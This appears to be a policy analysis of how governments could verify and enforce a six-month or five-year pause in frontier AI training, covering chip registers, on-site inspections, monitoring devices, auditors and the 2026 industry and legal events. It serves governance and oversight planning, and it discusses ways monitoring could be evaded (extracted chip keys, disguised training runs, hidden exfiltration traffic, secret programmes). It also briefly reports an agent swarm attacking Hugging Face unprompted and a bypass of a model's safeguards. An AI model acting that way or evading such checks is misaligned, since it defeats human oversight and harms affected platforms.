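An order under existing law takes days to months. The American chip controls of October 2022 took effect within two weeks of their announcement, and the broader export rule of January 2025 gave companies about four months to comply. Existing law may also be enough to check companies at home. IFP, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that domestic enforcement may be feasible without new technology, because companies fear legal action. Chinese regulators already have a system of mandatory model registration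 and testing, built up over four years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

The time it takes to pass a new statute varies far more. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Germany's parliament voted to close the country's reactors less than four months after Fukushima. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year after that. Both fast laws followed a disaster, so a government that adopts a pause as a precaution can't count on the same speed.

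A statute should also let a regulator change the compute limit without new legislation. If each change took three years and algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit would be 27 times too loose by the time a change took effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points to the AI Act as a model, because the European Commission can update its FLOP thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. The paper suggests lowering the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

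International inspectorates have taken from months to years to start work after their treaties were signed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range missiles, in December 1987, and inspections began in July 1988. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, opened for signature in January 1993, but its inspectors did not start work until mid-1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force, so it has never had an on-site inspection. Each treaty also took years to negotiate before it was signed. Only a bilateral inspectorate has a precedent for starting within a year of signature.

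### Finding and counting the chips

Most set-up times for technical measures come from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They estimate how long each measure would take to design and put in place if governments were as determined as the United States was after 11 September. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the numbers, so the longer figure in each range is safer for planning.

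A chip register and inspections to confirm the declared number of chips would each take less than a year to set up, on their estimate. Owners report which chips they have and where, and update the register at every sale. Inspectors then visit and check the identifiers of a random sample. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Joint monitoring of the gates and cameras, so that nobody can remove chips between visits, would take up to two years.

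Sampling doesn't cover undeclared sites. Satellite images can help find the largest ones, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them alongside other methods in future AI agreements. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about six megawatts, while roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had more than ten megawatts. They therefore advise tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings.

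Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay shows roughly how far each chip is from the server. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years for this method. The method's weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its answers. If a violator extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

### Checking what the chips compute

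Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to make sure nobody uses them for forbidden training. This is easy if the chips are switched off. But if people keep using existing models, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines.

One method is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A lower ceiling makes this harder. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year, and a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> would use less than 1% of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours to rule one out. They would have to account for only about a fifth if the ceiling were 10<sup>26</sup> and the whole run had to take place at that site.

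Inspectors can test the records by rerunning a sample of the jobs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this without exposing secrets. When a job runs, the operator hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the code and data. Nobody can recover the originals from the string, but if the operator later substitutes different code or data, the string won't match. A neutral data centre built and secured by both countries then reruns the job and reports only whether it complied with the rules. Such a data centre may take years of joint work, because each country has to be sure that the other hasn't planted a flaw in the chips.

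Other devices monitor the hardware directly. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. Power meters indicate how hard the chips are working. Scher and Thiergart think that power use alone would probably not reveal that a state was disguising a training run, though temporary access to the code could help.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside it but only a slow link to the outside, which would carry a model's text output but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across several groups. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. But a single group of 128 H100s could still perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the method can't enforce MIRI's ceiling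 by itself. If progress is threefold a year, it would take almost four years before one group could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within a year, and the method would work against runs of that size until then.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two existing checks that take place inside the chip. With attestation, a chip proves that it is genuine and has current security updates. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and lets outsiders verify which program it is. It is unclear whether either would withstand a determined government that has the chips. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for new chips with stronger protection, including the time for them to make up a large share of the world's compute.

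Production policy affects how quickly a new chip design comes into wide use. Two years after the design enters production, chips made since then account for 84% of the world's computing power if output keeps growing at its recent rate, and about 65% if output is capped. If production halts, no chips with the new design are made, and governments have to add devices to existing chips instead.

One such device is a secure processor that is sealed in a casing with the AI chip and disables the chip if anyone opens the casing. Scher and Thiergart expect this approach to take one to three years. The processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and inspectors can fit it at the data centre.

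The remaining methods depend on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of six layers of verification, alongside on-chip checks, network taps and sensors. The three methods that depend on people need little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

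### How mature the technology was in 2026

None of the technical methods was mature. IFP counted barely 50 people working on technical verification worldwide, even by optimistic measures, and said most of the promising technologies had not reached working prototypes. The engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot that used network taps and repeated computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tried to defeat the monitoring and published its findings, including failures.

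Estimates of the remaining time differ. Plan A gives one to two years for data-centre monitoring devices, according to Astral Codex Ten. Harack and colleagues think that devices separate from the AI chip might take only several months of focused work. But they class rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort, though they also write "a few years" in the text.

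Part of the gap arises because the groups want the system to withstand different things. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training works well across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly and that military data centres are included. Building a device is also much quicker than showing that a hostile government can't fool it. Baker and colleagues expect that both the on-chip and the off-chip methods will remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

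All of these estimates count from the start of a serious effort. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years. Two years later, the field had only reached small pilots because governments had not made that effort, so the time since 2024 doesn't count toward the estimates.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies. They would have read-only access to job logs, code and messages, which most companies already record, and the right to question staff. Inspectors might learn trade secrets, but the commentary argues that both governments can steal most of them anyway.

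This is a good temporary solution for known companies. It is less reliable if a government helps a company falsify its logs, and it doesn't cover chips that inspectors haven't found. Without better technology, a pause would also be more disruptive. As IFP notes, an agreement reached today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. Governments that refused intrusive inspections could still pause by shutting down data centres, but people would lose many of the AI services that they could keep in a better-prepared pause.

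### The two timetables together

The table combines the opening dates with the set-up times. It uses *R* = 10<sup>26</sup>, threefold progress and hardware growth of 1.4-fold a year. The latest start assumes the longest set-up time. The loophole that statutes are meant to close opens in month 28, because that is when the first of five earlier informal commitments broke down. The loophole that inspectorates are meant to close opens in month 12, when a secret programme begun on the first day would catch up in Gan's base case.

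| Measure | Set-up time | Loophole | Opens | Latest start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company declarations | Weeks | Known companies keep training | First day | Weeks before the pause |
| Order under existing law | 2 weeks to 4 months | Known companies keep training | First day | 4 months before |
| Register and inspection, clusters of 10,000 chips | Up to 1 year | Hidden large clusters | First day | 1 year before |
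| Monitoring devices, large data centres | 1 to 3 years | Training disguised as permitted work | First day | 3 years before |
| International inspectorate | 7 months to over 4 years | Secret national programme | Month 12 | Over 3 years before |
| Register and inspection, clusters of 1,000 chips | Up to 1 year | Training on medium clusters | Month 18 | Month 6 |
| New statute | 6 weeks to 39 months | Government relaxes an informal pause | Month 28 | 11 months before |
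| Register, clusters of 16 chips | 2 years | Training on small clusters | Month 52 | Month 28 |
| Monitoring devices, small clusters | 1 to 3 years | Training on small clusters | Month 52 | Month 16 |
| New chips with built-in checks | 2 to 5 years | Training on small clusters | Month 52 | 8 months before |

The two-year figure for small clusters comes from the timetable in the appendix to MIRI's draft. The figures for devices on small clusters are the least certain, because most of these methods are meant for large sites. Baker and colleagues, for instance, consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

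A pause is still possible if a measure misses its start date. If monitoring devices are late, inspectors can work inside the data centres, or governments can switch some of the centres off. If a treaty is slow, two countries can begin inspections under an interim agreement. The search for large hidden clusters is the hardest measure to replace.

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, has no fixed place in the table. If someone steals the weights, governments can no longer control who runs the model. Scher and Thiergart list this protection among the tasks to start early, because security good enough to keep out the most capable governments could take many years.

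### Why a register for year five has to start in the first months

If algorithms improve threefold a year, as the table assumes, the loophole opens in month 52, and governments can wait until month 28 to start registering clusters of sixteen chips. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the loophole opens in month 28, and registration has to start by month 4. At a quarter of the threefold rate, registration can wait about eight years. Nobody will know in month 4 which rate applies. Registering too early would add some paperwork, but that is better than leaving chips that inspectors may never find.

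Waiting also makes the task larger, because the stock of chips grows and more of them are resold. New chips are easy to register as they leave the factory because, by Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Resold chips are harder to follow, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart were already advising governments to track H100 resales closely throughout 2025.

A late register would leave even the early loopholes open, because governments don't know how large an unregistered cluster is. A thousand missing chips pose little danger for four years if they are spread across sixty small companies, but they become dangerous in month 18 if they are all in one building. Governments can't know which loophole they face until they have found most of the chips.

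The register also has to come before other measures. Engineers can develop a monitoring device while officials are still looking for chips, but they can't install it on chips that officials haven't found. Suppose the register takes two years and fitting the devices takes another year. If the devices have to be working on small clusters by month 52, the register has to start by month 16, a year earlier than its own deadline. At tenfold progress, it would have to start eight months before the pause.

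## Measures for a pause of about six months

A six-month pause would end before governments had finished most of the measures in that timetable, including an international inspectorate, monitoring devices and the search for the smallest clusters.

A pause this short needs almost none of these measures. Better algorithms would weaken a compute limit by a factor of about three at most, and a rival that starts half a year behind probably couldn't catch up before the pause ended. The main task is to stop a handful of known companies at the same time and check that they have stopped. Large hidden clusters would still be a danger from the first day, and governments would have to look for them with sales records and intelligence.

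Governments can order a six-month pause without first defining dangerous AI. Each company could publicly declare its largest clusters and planned training runs, and governments could then issue an order forbidding those runs by name. The list only has to last six months, so it doesn't matter that it would be out of date within a year or two.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all key actors. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

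No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

Altman's answer illustrates the main objection to the letter, that companies would spend more than six months preparing their next large training run anyway. A company at that stage can keep a promise not to train a larger model for six months without changing its plans.

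A six-month ban on new training runs might not delay the release of a model that has already been trained. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, after testing and adjusting it. If such a ban had begun that August, it would have ended before the release without delaying it.

Astral Codex Ten calls the letter a watered-down compromise that people signed in support of various stronger positions. One was a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers had better models to study. It would last slightly less time than the lead over the nearest rival. But perhaps nobody would know when AI was about to become dangerous or how long the lead was.

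### What a short pause has to forbid

If the rules cover only the start of large training runs, companies lose very little time. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay gains two or three days, which in proportion would be nine to thirteen days for a six-month delay. The gain would probably be larger, because the lack of a new base model would increasingly hold back other research, but most of the six months would still be wasted.

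Restricting how a company uses its new models internally seems to achieve more than postponing a single training run. A waiting period would bar the company from using a new model to help develop later ones for some weeks. In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait, applied to every new model as progress speeds up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the waiting period applies repeatedly, while the run is postponed only once.

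| Activity | What a company gains if it may continue | Rule that would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | A stronger base model | No new runs, and a halt to current ones |
| Experiments | Tested designs for the next run | No chips for capability research |
| Data generation | Training material for the restart | No AI-generated data from outside, and no training on customer data |
| Post-training | More capable versions of finished models | No updates that raise capability |
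| Internal deployment | AI labour for research | No use of models in AI development |

Governments could cover most of this table with one rule. The AI Futures Project suggests that they could require companies to use all their compute for inference, or running existing models, for outside customers. Training, experiments and internal AI agents would stop because the company would have no chips available for its own work, but it would still earn money from customers. Any chips it could not use for customers would stand idle.

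The rule has gaps. The AI Futures Project notes that companies might stockpile data for later use, and that their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. An outside firm could also pose as a customer, have the model generate training data and sell the data back. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customer use. In a six-month pause, this agreement has to continue after the pause ends, or a company could store the records and train on them in the seventh month. Two laboratories could also become each other's customers, so the rules would have to prevent them from using a rival's model for research.

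A strict version of the rule would stop safety research too. The AI Futures Project would like to allow it, but thinks regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. For a first pause of six months, a short list of approved safety projects might be good enough, since a mistake on the list would have little time to do damage.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

The less compute a forbidden activity uses, the more of a company's chip-hours auditors must account for to rule it out. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, or about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total over six months. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in late 2026, would take 16% of that, so auditors could rule it out by accounting for 90% of the chip-hours. Post-training that used 10<sup>26</sup>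 FLOP would take only 1.6%, so they would have to account for more than 98%, and even then they could miss small experiments.

Auditors would therefore need to see more than totals. The AI Futures Project wants them to have the access of a privileged employee, so that they can check whether work the company has labelled as external really is. Amodei proposed something similar, called "embedded evaluators", in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it at once. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. So even a willing company needed up to eleven weeks to get started, almost half of a six-month pause. Governments could save much of that time by vetting auditors and settling the terms of their access beforehand.

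Forcing an unwilling company to admit auditors is harder. Giving a government agency the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress, according to the AI Futures Project. Without one, auditors would need the company's consent, which it might give to avoid a harsher order.

Relying on whistleblowers takes less preparation. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and legal protection for people who report breaches might be enough to check how companies use their compute, provided the penalties are harsh. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A breach of a pause may not always count as a catastrophic risk, so companies should also waive confidentiality agreements for staff who report breaches, which they could do in a day. Someone would probably reveal a large training run, because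 it involves many people, but a few researchers running small experiments could keep them secret more easily.

### How the companies responded in 2026

In July 2026, people inside the AI laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They wanted this effort because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

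In the first of two essays, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

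Endorsing a slower pace did not commit anyone to stopping, and Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described an industry split over a coordinated slowdown. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei viewed the accord more favorably, as support for steps like the embedded evaluators.

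Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between the companies are also legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the obvious problem, since an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Governments can deal with this quickly if they want to. In March 2020, the American competition authorities promised to answer companies' questions about joint work on the pandemic within seven days.

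In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is compatible with Lifland's two or three days, because a six-week delay can make a company fall behind its competitors and still hardly change when somebody develops dangerous AI. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

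It was encouraging how fast company heads agreed in public in the autumn, but what followed was much less so. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Anthropic could point to one postponed run, and its research was continuing. For companies to stop everything in the table on the same day, someone has to write the terms before company heads next agree.

### The order of 12 June

The American government had acted much faster in June. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

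The department used an "is informed" letter, with which it notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

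On 26 June the US government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The episode shows that a government can make a large AI company switch off its best products in an evening, with no new law and no inspectors. But the order took existing models away from the public and left Anthropic free to train new ones, which is nearly the reverse of most pause proposals. It also applied only to Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. To work as a pause, such an order would have to cover all the leading companies at once, or those left out would gain the customers and the lead.

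Even what the order did had a doubtful legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries but applied it to foreigners in general. It also argues that calling this an export by Anthropic is a stretch, because a user who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

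Export law fits a halt to training even less well, because a model that American staff train on American soil doesn't leave the country. Controls on the weights would shut foreign employees out of the work, including, as Rozenshtein warns, some of the researchers needed to fix the problems. Another possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act is therefore a reasonable basis for requiring declarations, but no one has tested whether it would support a ban on training. A weak legal basis matters less for a six-month pause than for a five-year one, because a full lawsuit can take longer than six months, but a judge could also suspend the pause within days.

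The June directive also did some harm to trust. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the White House had issued an executive order earlier that month that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the directive the regime that the White House had disclaimed, applied with less process. The Center for American Progress, on the left, described what followed as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Companies that expect arbitrary orders may be slower to declare their clusters and training plans.

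### Domestic rules and the objection about China

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation. It published tentative proposals shortly after the employees' statement. It considers a full pause the simplest of them, to be used as a stopgap until there are rules that let some training resume.

The next step would be to fix how companies divide their compute. They might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, they would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would then be funding work that its competitors got free. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about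 5% and raise it once the rules seemed to work, because researchers who have to publish their work may avoid using their company's best methods.

An alternative is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows progress most when progress is fastest. It also means the public gets a new model before that model can help build the next one. Auditors would have to judge when a model is helping with AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

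The most ambitious proposal is a legal ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. In the summer, the AI Futures Project said this would be ideal if run well. By December, Lifland was pointing to a newer post in which the group argued that a risk ceiling was not the right method for now. The group says a ceiling needs more preparation than the other rules. It also needs numerical risk estimates, which METR's existing report does not contain, so it is unlikely to be ready for a six-month pause.

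One objection to all of these rules is that China would use the time to catch up. A similar worry applies to companies, since Astral Codex Ten notes that those most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey. An order that binds every American laboratory removes the worry about companies but not the one about China.

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons why a pause might not lose the United States its lead over China. China might slow down as well, because it also wants AI to be safe. If it did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies are also far from able to keep out a hostile state's spies, so if they raced ahead, China might soon steal the results. If companies worked hard on security during a pause, the United States could even have a larger lead when it mattered.

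The last reply is the most interesting but the least certain, because security good enough to stop a state could take years. The point about speeding up again is stronger. Six months is within the year that the group thinks China would need, though a pause would use up much of the lead and make a second pause harder. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that there are other ways to restrain China and notes that Amodei supports three bills for that purpose.

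A joint pause with China would avoid the objection, but it could not rely on whistleblowers and friendly auditors. The AI Futures Project, like IFP, expects that without preparation, such a pause might mean shutting down most AI chips for a time.

### What to start if the pause may be extended

A government planning a six-month pause can ignore measures that take longer than six months to build only if it has ruled out an extension, because a longer pause would require them.

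From the first day of the pause, companies should keep all their job logs, and chip sellers should keep all their sales records. This costs almost nothing, and it would let inspectors who arrive a year later check what happened at the start. An approved laboratory should also train the first reference model for measuring algorithmic progress, so that later tests have a baseline.

Work on the register of chips should begin at once, starting with the largest clusters. Work on monitoring devices, talks with China about inspections, and a bill giving the regulator lasting powers should also begin immediately. The fastest start on record for an inspectorate is seven months from signature. Even at that pace, one agreed on the first day of the pause would start work a month after the pause was due to end. An extension would therefore have to rely at first on resident auditors and perhaps some closed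 data centres.

The rules also have to say who decides whether to extend the pause, and when. If the decision comes in the last week, companies will already have hired staff, reserved chips and prepared data for the restart, and they will strongly resist a delay. Deciding about two months before the end would leave time to renew orders and agree new terms. It would help to name the conditions for the decision in advance, such as whether auditors have had full access and whether the companies have met a security standard.

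When the six months end, the government could move to a slowdown instead of fully extending the pause or fully restarting training. It could prepare by trying out the division of compute at a few companies during the pause, so that auditors would already know how to check the slowdown's rules. If the trial failed, the government would find out while training was still stopped.

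## Measures for a pause of about five years

In five years, a rival that is six months behind would have ample time to catch up. The world's stock of chips could also multiply, and better algorithms could make a fixed compute limit far too loose. An order to a few American companies would therefore not be enough.

A pause of this length needs five further measures. The United States and China must agree to stop together, register existing chips, and let factories deliver new ones only to monitored sites. Inspectors must stay at those sites throughout the pause, because a check on the first day cannot detect a training run in the third year. The parties must also revise the limits on a schedule. If algorithms improve at half their usual rate, MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has to fall by about 42% a year to remain equally restrictive, reaching 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> after five years.

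### The sequence of Plan A

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A, is the most detailed account of how such measures could fit together. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American government makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to.

In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029. They declare their chips and stop large-scale AI research for about six months, according to the group's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train and sell the models, but only in monitored data centres. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks, the parties nearly stop making it more capable, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*.

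In the scenario, development resumes in 2040, once governments trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence has to meet a stricter standard of safety. It arrives soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says this timing is only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

| Period | AI development | World's stock of AI chips |
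| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | Large-scale research stops for about six months | Governments count it |
| 2030–34 | Ceiling rises to the level of top human experts | Grows about 1,000-fold |
| 2035–39 | Near-total pause | Grows about tenfold more |
| 2040 | Restart | About 10,000 times the 2030 stock |

The last column follows from growth rates that Tom Davidson of Forethought quotes from one of the plan's supplements. They imply fivefold growth a year in the early 2030s, twice the recent rate, which would require robots that can build factories and power stations. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who has spent years in industrial settings, thinks researchers badly underestimate how long that takes. If so, the chips will accumulate more slowly, which would make the plan safer but less useful.

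### Inside the audited data centres

Plan A has two kinds of data centre. Inference centres run approved models for customers, and only the models' output may leave them. Research centres handle all training and experiments, with auditors and monitoring devices from both countries on site.

Almost everything that happens in a research centre becomes public, including the code, the experiments and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone can buy time on the chips and run the experiments that a company's own staff could run. The models' weights and some of the data stay secret. If the weights were public, a secret programme could start from the most advanced models, and users could remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to design a biological weapon.

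To protect the weights, the group would limit data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that leaves. At that rate, copying out a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than four months if a thief could use the whole channel, but about 32 years if the thief could disguise only 1% of the traffic. Astral Codex Ten's claim that stealing a model over the network would take decades is therefore true only if thieves have to hide what they send. Security depends mainly on how well auditors can spot hidden data.

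Permanent monitoring could combine network taps with random checks of the operator's committed records, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes. The same equipment can check that a site runs only approved models.

The group wants research published mainly so that governments make better decisions. Otherwise, the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies that officials were trying to regulate. Publication would also let far more people work on alignment, and a cheat could not predict what analyses the public would run on the logs. However, secret programmes could read the research too. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under open research, 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could come and go, and 14% if they could not leave. The group accepts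 the leaks because it fears poor regulation more than secret programmes.

### More chips and slower algorithms

The central choice in Plan A is to let compute grow while holding algorithms back. Much of the reason is that algorithmic ideas can leak through anyone who remembers them, whereas guards can stop someone from removing a truckload of chips.

Extra compute also lets developers use safer designs that are less efficient. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which helps people notice when something is wrong. A model that reasoned in numbers no human could read might do the same work with fewer chips. A company in a race has good reason to switch to such a model, but two governments with plenty of chips could agree to ban it.

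Governments would restrict dangerous methods directly, and the authors expect open research to help by removing the reward for finding them. A company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can copy the same week. But whoever uses a method first still gains something, and researchers like to publish. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since accepted that controlling dangerous methods would depend mostly on regulation.

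Regulation might not slow progress enough. Another commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new set of training data. Its model seems slightly cleverer, though no benchmark shows it. By the time American officials have understood the problem and reached the president, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The commenter doubts that regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. Even halving the rate would help, because a fixed limit would then weaken 16-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

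Davidson suggests the opposite approach, banning new chip factories and data centres and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. More progress would leak to secret programmes, and developers would have to deal with unreadable reasoning sooner. But far fewer chips would be available to anyone who broke the deal. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer and argues for starting with the one governments can more easily reverse. They can build data centres later if needed, but nobody will want to demolish thousands of working ones.

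*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, another co-author, thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if fast growth brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the parties can be relied on to destroy the chips if the deal fails. Nobody can be confident of the last two conditions today, so Davidson's starting point looks better. It looks better still for a government that wants only a five-year pause at the present level, because developers who aren't training stronger models don't need extra chips to make such models safe.

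### Destroying the chips if the deal collapses

The more chips there are, the less warning an intelligence explosion would give. Davidson reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about three days in 2035, with 1,000 times the chips, and 14 hours in 2040. This estimate may well break down long before explosions shorten to hours, since experiments take time however many chips are available. But most of the warning time disappears before the pause begins, so a cap on chips starting only in 2035 would come too late to save much of it.

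One proposed measure is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China would build its own in Canada. The host countries would receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal collapsed, China would move to seize the American chips, and the Americans would destroy them first. The same would happen in Canada with the roles reversed. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. The United States and China would each keep a smaller reserve at home, in proportion to what they had before the deal.

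Davidson sees three difficulties. The rival has to detect a breach within days, before an explosion is over. It then has to destroy the chips before the cheat can send troops to defend them or copy the weights elsewhere. Finally, it has to be willing to do so, even though it would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

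The choice would be especially hard for China. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but their reserves still match the old shares of 80% and 8%. If the United States cheated and China carried out the threat, China would drop from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. If China cheated and the United States carried out the threat, the United States would gain from the same change. The threat therefore deters China more than it deters the United States.

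Davidson's suggested fixes include keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres and, more drastically, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. A false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

### Breakdown and secret programmes

One of the plan's authors gives about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years. A co-author gives about a 20% chance that a secret programme overtakes the legal developers or is on course to. The co-author thinks a breakdown would be slightly less bad than a successful secret programme, but worries about it at least as much.

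If the risk of a pause breaking down is constant over time, a 50% risk over ten years means a 29% risk over five. The AI Futures Project expects a secret programme to need well over ten years to reach superintelligence, so shortening the pause to five years reduces that risk by more. In its example, China hides 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has 200 million, half of them used for AI research. A reader asked why the hidden project would finish only around 2044, when a company racing in 2030 would be about a year from superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends on compute, and the hidden project has very little.

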